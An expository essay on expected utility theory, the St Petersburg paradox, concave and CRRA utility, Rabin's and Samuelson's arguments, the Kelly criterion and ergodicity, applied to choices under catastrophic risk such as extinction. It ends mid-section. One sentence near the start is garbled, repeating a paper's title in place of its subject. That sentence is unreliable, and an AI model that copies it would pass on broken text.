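# Expected utility, the St Petersburg paradox and choosing under catastrophic risk

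## The St Petersburg game and the rule it challenges

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent should choose when she is unsure what her options will lead to. She gives each possible outcome a number for how highly she values it and multiplies that number by the outcome's probability. She then adds up the products for each option and picks the option with the largest total. Lara Buchak, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns the means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. An older rule considered only amounts of money. The St Petersburg paradox, a gambling puzzle from 1713, did much to discredit that rule, and versions of the puzzle also raise problems for expected utility theory.

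### Lotteries, expected value and utility

A lottery, or prospect, is a list of possible outcomes, each with its probability. Probabilities run from 0 to 1, and those in a single lottery add up to 1. Take a fair coin that pays 100 dollars on heads and nothing on tails. The expected value of this lottery is the sum of each amount times its probability:

$$0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 0 = 50.$$

No toss ever pays 50 dollars. The figure is the average payment per toss that a player can count on over a very long series, and this is an old reason for caring about it. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, a paper from 2026, still introduces *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026)

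's own treatment of risky choice with expected value, as the best long-run policy for repeated play.

Utilities are numbers assigned to outcomes so that an agent prefers the option with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. Suppose Anna values a fair coin flip for 100 dollars or nothing exactly as much as a sure 40 dollars. If 0 dollars has a utility of 0 and 100 dollars has a utility of 1, the coin flip has an expected utility of 0.5, so 40 dollars must also have a utility of 0.5. A 45 per cent chance of 100 dollars has a higher expected value than a sure 40 dollars (45 dollars against 40) but a lower expected utility (0.45 against 0.5). If Anna follows expected utility, she will choose the sure 40 dollars over this gamble.

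In symbols, for outcomes $x_i$ with probabilities $p_i$ and a utility function $u$, the two quantities are

$$\text{expected value} = \sum_i p_i x_i, \qquad \text{expected utility} = \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i).$$

The numbers 0 and 1 in Anna's case were arbitrary. Buchak compares utility scales to temperature scales, because multiplying every utility by a positive constant and adding another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves the agent's choices unchanged. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson warn in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) that two people can share every preference, including those between lotteries, while one finds the options wonderful or horrible and the other finds them all middling. One therefore cannot add Anna's utilities to Ben's without further assumptions.

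### The game

A fair coin is tossed until it lands heads for the first time. If that happens on toss $n$, the player wins $2^n$ dollars.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Prize (dollars) | Probability × prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1,024 | 1 |
| $n$ | $1/2^n$ | $2^n$ | 1 |

Each further toss halves the probability and doubles the prize, so every row adds exactly 1 to the expected value:

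$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 4 + \tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 8 + \cdots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \cdots$$

The sum grows without limit, although every prize is finite. Someone who maximises expected money should therefore pay any finite entrance fee, even her house and savings. Yet she has a 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 chance of winning at most 4 dollars. If she pays 1,000 dollars, she comes out ahead only if the first nine tosses are all tails, which has a probability of 1 in 512.

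The philosopher Ian Hacking thought that few people would pay even 25 dollars to play. Many commentators agree, according to Robert Martin's 1998 entry *The St. Petersburg Paradox* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A player who pays 25 dollars loses money in 15 games out of 16.

The St Petersburg game is an apparent counterexample to a rule that many took to define sensible gambling, because following the rule in this game looks absurd. It is not strictly a paradox. In *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Martin Peterson points out that no formal contradiction follows from the game.

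### What a finite bank changes

An obvious reply is that nobody could honour the bet. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey wrote that anyone who offers the game is a liar, because he pretends to have an indefinitely large bank. Suppose the bank holds $2^{30}$ dollars, a little over 1 billion, and hands over everything it has whenever the player would be owed more. The first thirty outcomes each add 1 dollar to the expected value. All the later outcomes together have a probability of $1/2^{30}$ and pay $2^{30}$ dollars, so they add 1 more. The expected value is therefore 31 dollars, or 30 if the bank pays nothing after thirty tails. Making the bank 1,024 times as rich adds only 10 dollars, because it allows just ten more doublings of the prize.

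The infinite price therefore depends entirely on prizes that no one could pay, but removing those prizes does not fully solve the puzzle. Half of the truncated game's 30-dollar value comes from the sixteenth toss onward, and a player gets that far in only one of every 32,768 games on average. Someone unwilling to pay 30 dollars has the same complaint as before, on a smaller scale, that a very unlikely event contributes too much of the total. Martin observes that the game would be worth exactly Hacking's 25 dollars if the casino stopped at 25 tosses, but he sees no reason for players to have that limit in mind, since the limits set by human lifespans or the survival of the sun are so much higher.

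Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson argued in 2012 that the problem arises for anyone who gives the bank's promise even the slightest credence. A player who thinks there is one chance in a trillion that the offer is genuine must multiply an infinite expected payoff by one trillionth, and the result is still infinite. The prizes also need not be money. The game theorist Robert Aumann suggested in 1977 that a ticket might lead to religious or aesthetic experiences, or to research with spectacular results, none of which are limited by a bank's funds. Jeffrey's reply gives a good reason not to pay a fortune to a casino, but it leaves open what a rational agent should do if the stakes really can grow very large.

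### From Basel to St Petersburg

The puzzle began with a die. On 9 September 1713 the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote to Pierre Rémond de Montmort, the author of a book on games of chance, and asked what a player should expect if he throws until he gets a six and his prize runs 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on with the number of throws. Montmort replied that the problem had no difficulty and did not work it out. Nicolaus did, in a letter of February 1714 that Richard Pulskamp has translated in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). Let the game be worth $x$. One time in six the player gets 1 coin at once. Otherwise he faces the same game with every prize doubled, worth $2x$. Hence

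$$x = \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{5}{6}\cdot 2x,$$

which gives $x = -\tfrac{1}{4}$: a negative price for a game that can only pay. Nicolaus took the absurd answer as a sign that the expectation was infinite, and concluded that the just value of a gamble is not always the average. Montmort could not bring himself to abandon the rule. He promised to return to the problem, and in December 1716 asked for more time on the ground that he was "absent-minded and lazy".

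Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, replaced the die with a coin in a letter of 21 May 1728. His prizes began at 1 coin instead of 2, so each outcome added one half to the sum, which was still infinite. Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, published his treatment in 1738 in the journal of the St Petersburg academy, from which the paradox takes its name. Both men proposed valuing money by its usefulness to the person who receives it, which grows more slowly than the amount.

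### Money, welfare and utility

In 1732 Nicolaus told his cousin Daniel that the theory was most ingenious but did not solve the problem. Nicolaus had asked what one player owes another for the game to be fair, and Daniel had answered with the pleasure or use that a player gets from his winnings, so the two men wanted to take an expectation of different things. This kind of misunderstanding still occurs, and "maximise the expected value" can still mean at least three rules, which have to be judged separately.

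In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (English translation, 1954), Daniel Bernoulli objects to valuing a gamble by its expected money, using an example that needs no infinite sums. A very poor man finds a lottery ticket that will pay 20,000 ducats or nothing with equal probability, so its expected value is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thinks the poor man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. If both are right, no single price can measure what the ticket is worth to everyone. The St Petersburg game with prizes in money is a more dramatic objection to the same rule.

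Bernoulli's objection relies on the diminishing value of money, so it no longer applies if we replace money with welfare or lives saved. A second 10,000 ducats does less for a person than the first, but the second thousand people a vaccine saves have as much to lose as the first thousand. Someone can therefore reject maximizing expected money and still maximize expected lives saved. However, her rule still faces the St Petersburg game if the prizes are in whatever she values. Peterson's example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is days in Heaven, and he sees no clear reason why later days there should be worth less than earlier ones.

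Caution can also be a reason not to maximise the expected number of lives saved. A health minister might have to choose between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a gamble with an even chance of saving 2,100 people and otherwise saving none. The gamble saves 1,050 people on average. If she can reasonably choose to save the 1,000, then a rational person need not maximise expected lives saved.

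Her choice is consistent with the rule of expected utility. If saving nobody has a utility of 0, saving 1,000 people 0.6 and saving 2,100 people 1, then the sure option has an expected utility of 0.6 and the gamble 0.5. Refusing a favourable bet, in money or in lives, is therefore not by itself evidence against expected utility theory. An objector needs either a reasonable set of choices that no assignment of utilities can fit, or a version of the game whose prizes are fixed in units of utility, so that they already include any discount on large prizes. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025), a paper on betting, attributes one common error to confusing the payoffs of a bet with utilities in the sense of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave the theory its modern form in 1944. People can easily make the same mistake when the payoffs are lives.

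The difference between the rules for welfare and for utility depends on what one thinks utility is. According to Buchak's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists hold that utility corresponds to something real, such as strength of desire or perceived goodness, while others treat it as a convenient way to represent preferences. The minister has made a mistake if utility is the amount of good and each life saved adds the same amount. If utility only represents her preferences, she has made no mistake, but she also cannot use the theory to judge how much caution is too much.

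### When the choice comes only once

Much of the appeal of averages comes from repetition. A game that pays 12 dollars when a die shows a six, and nothing otherwise, pays close to 2 dollars a play over thousands of plays. A casino can rely on that figure even if each customer plays only once. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Martin asks why the long-run average should guide a person who will play a single time, but sets the question aside as a puzzle about games in general. Setting it aside does little harm for most bets, because a life contains many small gambles and good luck in some offsets bad luck in others. But if a choice might kill everyone, neither later gambles nor other people's gambles could offset the loss.

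Suppose a government could adopt a technology that has a 99 per cent chance of making every life 2 per cent better and a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. If we count only the people now alive, and set their present welfare at 1 and extinction at 0, adopting it raises expected welfare from 1 to 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098, so by that standard the government should go ahead. Now suppose instead that extinction has a utility of 0, the present world 0.995 and the improved world 1. Going ahead then has an expected utility of 0.99, which is less than 0.995, so the government should refuse. The probabilities and outcomes are the same in both calculations. The recommendation changes because the value of the present world, on a scale from 0 for extinction to 1 for the improved world, rises by about 0.015, from 1/1.02 (roughly 0.98) to 0.995.

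Refusing every gamble with everything at stake would avoid such sums, but that rule is hard to live by. Daniel Bernoulli did hold that a man who risks his whole fortune acts like a simpleton, however large the possible gain, which follows from the particular curve he chose for the utility of money. Steele and Stefánsson note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that many people deny they would accept any probability of death in exchange for 10 dollars, yet the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a 10-dollar bill, despite a tiny chance of being killed by a car. They therefore accept the trade at some probability, even if they have never thought about which.

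Economists who weigh the gains from advanced AI against the risk of human extinction have to state how much risk a given gain would justify, and they usually do so with a utility function. The St Petersburg game leaves open whether an agent should rank options by expected utility when a small chance of an enormous gain, or of ruin, dominates the sum, and which utilities she should use if she does.

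## Diminishing value of money: the concave utility function

The oldest proposal for choosing utilities is that each additional coin adds to a person's utility, but less than the coin before it. The graph of such a function rises and gradually flattens, a shape called concave. With a concave function, the enormous prizes in the St Petersburg game count for far less than their amount in money, so the game can be worth only a modest price even though its expected payout is infinite.

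### Cramer's cap and his square root

In his letter of 1728, which Bernoulli quotes at length, Cramer blamed the infinite sum on the huge prizes that a player wins after a hundred or a thousand tosses. He wrote that a sensible man gets no more pleasure from such a prize than from 10 or 20 million ducats. He therefore counted every prize above $2^{24}$ ducats (about 16.8 million) as exactly $2^{24}$. His prizes were half those in the dollar game, so the first 24 tosses add 12 ducats to the expectation. All later outcomes together add 1 more, as they did with the limited bank, so the game is worth 13 ducats.

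The reason for this cap lies with the player, who would not care about the extra money even if the bank could pay it. Cramer did not quite believe this himself. He granted that 100 million ducats give more satisfaction than 10 million, only not ten times as much. So he tried a second function, in which satisfaction is the square root of the amount and 40 million ducats please a man twice as much as 10 million. The expected utility of the game becomes

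$$\tfrac12\sqrt1+\tfrac14\sqrt2+\tfrac18\sqrt4+\cdots=\frac{1}{2-\sqrt2}\approx 1.71.$$

Each term is about 0.71 times the one before, so the sum is finite, at about 1.71. The game is therefore worth 2.9 ducats, the amount whose square root is 1.71. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 2.9 as the expected utility, but it is the equivalent in money.) The dollar game, with its doubled prizes, is worth 5.83 dollars. Cramer thought 2.9 ducats was a trifling amount, but closer than 13 to what ordinary people would pay.

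### Bernoulli's logarithm

Cramer's calculation leaves out what the player already owns, so a beggar and a banker would pay the same. Bernoulli made existing wealth the centre of his theory. He compares two men who live on the income from their fortunes, one with 100,000 ducats and the other with 100,000 half-ducats. A ducat means to the richer man exactly what a half-ducat means to the poorer, so a gain of one whole ducat gives the poorer man twice as much utility. Bernoulli generalised this into a rule: a small gain $dx$ adds utility in proportion to its size and in inverse proportion to the wealth $x$ that the person already has. In symbols,

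$$du = b\,\frac{dx}{x}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad u(x) = b\ln x + \text{constant}.$$

With this logarithmic function, equal percentage gains add equal utility. Going from $1,000 to $2,000 adds as much utility as going from $1 million to $2 million.

Now suppose a player with wealth $w$ pays $c$ dollars to play the dollar version of the game. The highest price she should pay is the $c$ at which playing and declining have the same expected utility:

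$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{2^n}\ln\left(w-c+2^n\right)=\ln w.$$

One has to solve the equation for $c$ numerically. A player with 1,000 dollars should pay up to about 10.95 dollars, and a player with 1,000,000 dollars should pay up to about 20.87. The next table shows roughly how much some of the prizes add to these two prices. For someone who maximises expected money, every prize would add 1 dollar.

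| First heads on toss | Prize (dollars) | Added to the price at wealth 1,000 | Added to the price at wealth 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.007 | 0.68 |
| 25 | 33,554,432 | 0.0003 | 0.11 |

Prizes much smaller than the player's wealth count almost in full, while much larger ones count for very little. A thousandfold increase in wealth is about ten doublings, so about ten more prizes count almost in full and the price rises by about 10 dollars. Bernoulli remarked that a man would need a tremendous fortune for it to make sense to pay 20 ducats for the game. With his smaller prizes, the same equation gives a fortune of nearly 300 billion ducats.

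Bernoulli's function also explains why people buy and sell insurance. A Petersburg merchant is waiting for goods worth 10,000 rubles to come by sea. Five ships in every hundred sink on the route, so his expected loss is 500 rubles, but the cheapest insurance costs 800. Bernoulli calculates that the merchant should still buy it if his other wealth is below 5,043 rubles, and that an insurer should be willing to sell at that price if he owns at least 14,243. In that case the contract raises both men's expected utility, although the merchant pays 300 rubles more than his expected loss.

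### Measuring aversion to risk

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that an agent values as much as the gamble. In one of Bernoulli's examples, a man who owns 100 ducats stakes 50 on a fair coin, so he ends with either 50 or 150. For log utility, the certainty equivalent is $\sqrt{50\times150}$, or 86.6 ducats. Accepting this fair bet is therefore as bad for him as losing just over 13 ducats. If he owned 200 ducats, the same bet would be as bad as losing just over 6.

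The gap between a gamble's expected value and its certainty equivalent is the risk premium, the most expected value that the agent would give up to avoid the risk. The premium depends on how sharply the utility function bends. The bend alone cannot measure risk aversion, though, because multiplying every utility by ten makes the bend ten times as large without changing any choices. Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, developed a measure that such rescaling does not affect, and Kenneth Arrow arrived at the same measure.

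Toda (2017), in *Risk Aversion*, explains the measure with an agent of wealth $w$ who faces a small gamble that neither gains nor loses money on average. She can keep the gamble or pay a sum $a$ to avoid it. If we approximate her utility function near $w$ by its slope $u'$ and the rate $u''$ at which the slope changes, she is indifferent when

$$a \approx \tfrac12\,\sigma^2\left(-\frac{u''(w)}{u'(w)}\right),$$

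where $\sigma^2$ is the variance, here the average of the squared gains and losses. The expression in brackets is the Arrow-Pratt measure of absolute risk aversion. Multiplying it by wealth gives relative risk aversion, which concerns bets for a given fraction of what the agent owns. For log utility these are $1/w$ and 1.

A log-utility agent with 10,000 dollars would therefore pay only about 50 cents to avoid a coin flip for 100 dollars. To avoid a coin flip for 1,000 dollars, she would pay about 50 dollars, a hundred times as much for a stake ten times as large. Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970), in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, called a related trait size-of-risk aversion, meaning a willingness to pay a higher percentage above the fair price to insure against larger risks. The formula has the awkward consequence that people who maximise expected utility should hardly care about small risks.

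### The CRRA family and its limits

Economists mostly work with functions whose relative risk aversion is the same at every level of wealth. These functions form the CRRA family (constant relative risk aversion), and a single number, gamma, sets the curvature:

$$u(c)=\frac{c^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma}\quad(\gamma\neq1),\qquad u(c)=\ln c\quad(\gamma=1).$$

Here $c$ is wealth or, more often, consumption. If an agent becomes twice as rich, an extra dollar is worth $1/2^{\gamma}$ times as much to her as before. Suppose she is offered a coin flip that will either double or halve her wealth.

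| Gamma | Value of an extra dollar after wealth doubles | Certainty equivalent (present wealth = 1) | Lowest chance of doubling she would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 1.25 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.80 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.69 | 4/5 |

The coin flip raises her wealth by 25 per cent on average. With a gamma of 1 she is indifferent to it, but with a gamma of 3 she would give up 31 per cent of her wealth to avoid it.

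The curves differ even more at the extremes. If gamma is above 1, utility has an upper limit of $1/(\gamma-1)$. With a gamma of 2, for instance, the function is $1-1/c$, so present wealth of 1 has a utility of 0 and even the largest fortune has a utility below 1. Losing half her wealth would lower the agent's utility to $-1$, so she would refuse a coin flip that might halve her wealth, no matter how much she could win. With a gamma of 3, she would refuse any coin flip that put even 30 per cent of her wealth at risk.

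If gamma is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit. Logarithmic utility grows slowly, but each thousandfold increase in wealth adds the same 6.9 units, so some prize is always large enough to offset a given loss. Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that a St Petersburg game whose prizes grow fast enough again has infinite expected utility.

If gamma is 1 or more, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Any chance of ending with nothing then makes expected utility minus infinity, which is why Bernoulli thought it foolish to stake a whole fortune on any prize. This doesn't rule out the risks of ordinary life, because he counts the ability to earn as part of a person's wealth. By that definition, nobody has nothing unless they starve to death. He observes that even a beggar who makes 10 ducats a year would hardly take 50 to give up begging for good.

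That solution isn't available when the risk is death itself. An economist who treated extinction as zero consumption, with a gamma of 1 or more, would have to reject every technology that carried any risk of extinction, so she has to choose the utility of death separately. Gamma still determines how much the survivors gain from being richer, so it strongly affects the answer in Charles Jones's economic model of AI and extinction risk.

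Estimates of people's gamma do not settle whether the utility curve should have an upper limit. In *Relative Risk Aversion*, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025) collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that infer gamma from how consumption responds to the returns on savings. They found that researchers tend to publish estimates above the true figure, and that economists who choose a gamma for a model without estimating it tend to choose a still higher one. After correcting for publication bias, Elminejad and colleagues put the mean at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. Utility has an upper limit if gamma is anywhere in the finance range, but not if it is 1. The data also come from ordinary changes in consumption, which are weak evidence about the value of becoming a thousand times richer.

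Another defence of log utility is that maximising its expected value makes a gambler's wealth grow fastest over a very long series of bets. But Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim (2025) recount in *A resource theory of gambling* that economists, especially Paul Samuelson, objected that log utility represents only one of many attitudes to risk.

### Rabin's theorem

Many people would turn down a coin flip that would either lose them 100 dollars or win them 110. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that explaining this by concave utility has absurd consequences. Suppose a person would refuse this bet at any level of wealth. If she maximises expected utility and her utility is a concave function of her wealth, she must also refuse any coin flip that might lose her 1,000 dollars, even if she could win a billion.

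A short calculation shows why. Divide her possible wealth into bands of 110 dollars. Her refusal means that the next 110 dollars would add less utility than the last 100 dollars did. Because the curve flattens as it rises, the last 100 dollars added at most 10/11 as much as the last 110. Each band is therefore worth less than 10/11 of the band below it. Give the next 110 dollars a value of 1. Everything she could ever gain is then worth less than

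$$1+\tfrac{10}{11}+\left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^2+\cdots=11.$$

Below her present wealth, each band is worth at least 1.1 times the one above it. The first nine bands down, 990 dollars in all, are together worth more than $1.1+1.1^2+\cdots+1.1^9$, which is about 14.9. So losing 1,000 dollars would hurt her more than any gain could help.

The weak point is the assumption that she refuses the small bet at every level of wealth. Someone with log utility refuses it only if she has less than 1,100 dollars. A CRRA agent needs a gamma of about 9 to refuse it with 10,000 dollars, and about 90 with 100,000 dollars. These values are far too high for larger decisions. With a gamma of 9, the person with 10,000 dollars would not risk 900 dollars for any prize.

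So if people with comfortable incomes do refuse such bets, the diminishing value of money is probably not the reason. Rabin suspected loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss from one's present position more strongly than an equal gain. Unlike a concave utility of wealth, loss aversion depends on the change from where the person starts. Giving up expected utility does not by itself remove the difficulty, because arguments like Rabin's also apply to a broad class of rival theories, as *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) showed.

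This is a reason not to estimate gamma from small bets and then use it to decide how much risk a society should run. The objection does not apply to moderate values of gamma for large stakes, where the value of extra money falls substantially.

### From money to lives

A person's utility function can be concave because each extra dollar does her less good, or because she dislikes risk as such. Anna values an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing at 40 dollars. She may get half as much good from 40 dollars as from 100, in which case she is maximising her expected welfare. Or the good that money does her may be proportional to the amount, and she dislikes risk itself. We can write her utility as $u(x)=g(v(x))$, where $v(x)$ is the welfare she gets from $x$ dollars and $g$ represents her attitude to risks to her welfare. A curve in $v$ and a curve in $g$ can produce the same $u$, so we cannot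 tell from her choices between gambles over money which of the two is curved.

To separate them, we need evidence about how much good money does people when no gamble is involved. Bernoulli's comparison of the two fortunes is an argument of this kind, but he admits exceptions. A rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom may value that gain more than a poorer man would. If freedom is all he cares about, he would do well to stake everything he has on a double-or-nothing coin flip. Utility is therefore concave in money only to the extent that additional money does less good.

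Extra money is worth less to most people as they get richer, because they meet their most urgent needs first and spend later income on things that matter less. Lives saved, as in the vaccine example, do not lose value in this way. If we measured the good by the logarithm of the number of people alive, rescuing 1,000 people in a country of 1 billion would do about a thousandth as much good as rescuing 1,000 in a country of 1 million. Yet death would be just as bad for the people concerned in either country. The last few thousand people on Earth may be a special case, since the existence of all later generations would depend on them. But that is a reason to count the later generations too, and it does not justify valuing one life less because many others are safe.

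Anyone who wants a concave function for lives therefore has to defend it as a dislike of risk, and Rabin's argument applies to that too. The health minister who preferred saving 1,000 people for certain to an even chance of saving 2,100 was turning down a coin flip to lose 1,000 lives or gain 1,100, which is Rabin's small bet multiplied by ten. If her utility were the logarithm of the number of people alive afterwards, she would refuse the gamble only if the sure option left fewer than 11,000 people alive. To refuse it in a country of 1 million, she would need a gamma of about 90. If her utility is concave and depends only on how many people are alive, and she would refuse the gamble at any population size, she must also refuse a coin flip that risks 10,000 lives to save a billion.

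She can avoid this by attaching utility to the number of people saved in each decision, instead of the number alive afterwards. But then her choices depend on how she groups her decisions. She might refuse each of ten such gambles offered one at a time, yet accept all ten as a package.

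## Repeated bets, ruin and the long-run argument

A minister who refuses a single favourable gamble but accepts ten as a package can appeal to the oldest defence of expected value, which is that the average result of many independent bets comes close to the expectation. If she takes ten, she has a 62 per cent chance of saving more people than by always playing safe, and with 10,000 her chance of saving fewer is about one in a million.

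### The law of large numbers

The law of large numbers makes this defence exact. Suppose a person makes $n$ independent bets of the same kind, each with expected value $\mu$, and let $\bar X_n$ be her average result. Then for any margin $\varepsilon$ above zero,

$$P\left(|\bar X_n-\mu|>\varepsilon\right)\to 0 \quad\text{as } n\to\infty.$$

This is the weak form of the law. In the strong form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives, the average converges to the expectation with probability one. The average converges because good and bad luck partly cancel. If one bet has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $n$ bets has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$. But how much money people end up with depends on the total, whose standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt n$ and so keeps growing with more bets.

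The theorem requires many independent bets. An insurer who covers 10,000 houses in one valley against floods has made something close to a single bet. Using the theorem to guide decisions also requires small stakes and survival, because a person has to be able to place all the later bets. A gambler who stakes everything she has on each toss cannot bet again after one loss, however high the average payoff.

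None of these conditions holds for a single gamble with everything at stake, and some economists treat the development of advanced AI as such a gamble. We can't count the eight billion people exposed to it as eight billion separate bets, because a single event decides what happens to all of them.

### Samuelson's colleague

In *Risk and Uncertainty*, Paul Samuelson (1963) recalls offering some lunch colleagues a bet on a coin toss. They would win 200 dollars if they called it correctly and lose 100 if they did not. One of them declined because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. A hundred tosses would bring him 5,000 dollars on average. He would lose money only if he called fewer than 34 of them correctly, and the chance of that is about 1 in 2,300.

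Samuelson proved that these two answers are inconsistent for anyone who maximises expected utility and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series. The Economist's *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?* retells the argument backwards from the last toss. After 99 tosses the colleague should refuse the 100th, whatever has happened so far, so he should prefer 99 tosses to 100. By the same reasoning he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none. The near certainty of winning does not help, because his largest possible loss grows from 100 dollars to 10,000 as the chance of any loss shrinks.

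Samuelson's argument depends on the assumption that his colleague would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth. Samuelson warned in a footnote that a long sequence may be acceptable if the single bet becomes attractive at higher levels of wealth and losses at lower levels are not infinitely bad. Someone who refused at every level would have strange preferences. Suppose each further hundred dollars is worth to him a fixed fraction $r$ of the hundred before it. He refuses the bet everywhere if the next two hundreds are together worth less than the last hundred he already has, so that $r+r^2<1$ and $r$ is below about 0.62. The eleventh hundred dollars is then worth less than 1 per cent of the first, and he would refuse any coin flip that might cost him 200 dollars, however large the prize. Someone with log utility, by contrast, refuses Samuelson's bet only if he owns less than 200 dollars.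 So the colleague's mistake, as with Rabin's small bets, was probably to refuse the single toss.

Samuelson suspected that his colleague really wanted to divide the risk. A hundred bets of 1 dollar against 2 have the same expected gain as the single large bet, 50 dollars, but the standard deviation falls from 150 dollars to 15, and the colleague can never lose more than 100. Insurance works the same way. A company that doubles the number of ships it insures also doubles its largest possible loss, and its owners become safer only if they share the risk among more people. But nobody can divide a risk of human extinction this way, because each person is exposed to the whole of it.

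One might defend the colleague by saying that he picks whichever option will more probably leave him better off. Samuelson showed that this rule can rank options in a circle. Let X be a 51 per cent chance of winning 1 dollar and a 49 per cent chance of losing 100. Let Y be no bet, and let Z be a 51 per cent chance of losing 1 dollar and a 49 per cent chance of winning 100. X will probably turn out better than Y, and Y better than Z. Yet if the two bets are independent, Z turns out better than X 74 per cent of the time. Someone following the rule would also accept a 51 per cent chance of winning a million dollars and a 49 per cent chance of losing a million, a bet very few people would take.

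### Double the world or lose it

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen described a game with the same odds to Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. There is a 51 per cent chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49 per cent chance that everything disappears. Cowen asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

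After $n$ rounds there are either $2^n$ worlds, with probability $0.51^n$, or none. The expected number is therefore $1.02^n$.

| Rounds | Expected number of worlds | Chance that anything is left | Worlds if so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% | 2 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 3.5% | 32 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12% | 1,024 |
| 100 | 7.2 | $6\times10^{-30}$ | $1.3\times10^{30}$ |

According to the transcript of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), Bankman-Fried had just agreed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, someone who judges actions by the total happiness they produce. He felt "very strongly" that a Benthamite should be risk-neutral about social welfare. He accepted the game as a pure hypothetical after asking to assume that the two Earths would not interact, since otherwise a second one might not double the value. He never plainly agreed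 to repeated play, but he did not object when Cowen assumed he would keep playing. Cowen asked whether this would not "St. Petersburg paradox" everyone into nonexistence. Bankman-Fried replied that it would not necessarily do so, because it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, reprinted the exchange next to a remark by the judge who sentenced Bankman-Fried for fraud. The judge described him as willing to flip a coin on the continued existence of life on earth, which is more definite than what Bankman-Fried said in the transcript.

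Bankman-Fried's reply is correct for any fixed number of rounds, because there is always some chance of ending up with an enormous number of worlds, but it is wrong for a game that never ends, because the chance that anything survives is then zero.

If many civilisations played separately, the expected values in the table would approximate their average result. Of a million civilisations that each played ten rounds with their own coins, about 1,190 would survive with 1,024 worlds each, for a total of about 1.22 million worlds, or 1.22 per civilisation that played. An impartial observer who cared only about the total would therefore have a long-run argument for letting them all play. A single civilisation has no such argument, because it ends up with either 1,024 worlds or none.

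### Staking a fraction: the Kelly criterion

Gamblers have a standard way to avoid ruin in a favourable game, which is to stake only part of their wealth each time. In 1956 John Kelly worked out how large that part should be if a gambler wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible over an endless series of bets. For an even-money bet that she wins with probability $p$, staking a fraction $f$ multiplies her wealth by $1+f$ or $1-f$. Over a long series, the growth rate of her wealth settles at

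$$g(f)=p\ln(1+f)+(1-p)\ln(1-f),$$

which is highest at $f=2p-1$. With a coin that she wins 60 per cent of the time, she should stake 20 per cent of her wealth on each toss.

| Fraction staked | Growth of expected wealth per toss | Typical growth per toss in a long series |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 60% | 12% | −8.1% |
| 100% | 20% | ruin |

Her expected wealth is highest if she stakes everything, but typical growth peaks when she stakes 20 per cent and is already negative at 40. The logarithms appear because successive gains and losses multiply. Taking logarithms turns these products into sums, to which the law of large numbers applies.

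In Cowen's game, the Kelly stake would be 2 per cent of the world per round, but the game does not allow partial stakes. For an indivisible gamble like this one, Kelly's formula implies only that the player should refuse it.

Kelly's result is also about infinitely many bets. For a finite number, Arcos and colleagues find that a gambler must accept a lower chance of reaching a higher target return. The best strategies are those of CRRA agents with different values of gamma, and Kelly's stake is only one of these. The investment firm Elm Wealth (2016) notes that Kelly's formula implicitly assumes log utility. Someone with log utility stakes the Kelly fraction even on a single toss, so she does not need repetition to justify it.

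### Ergodicity economics

The physicist Ole Peters thinks that growth over time should replace expected utility. His standard example is a fair coin that raises a player's wealth by 50 per cent on heads and cuts it by 40 per cent on tails. Average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, since $(1.5+0.6)/2=1.05$. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by $1.5\times0.6=0.9$, so a player with equal numbers of each loses about 5 per cent a round.

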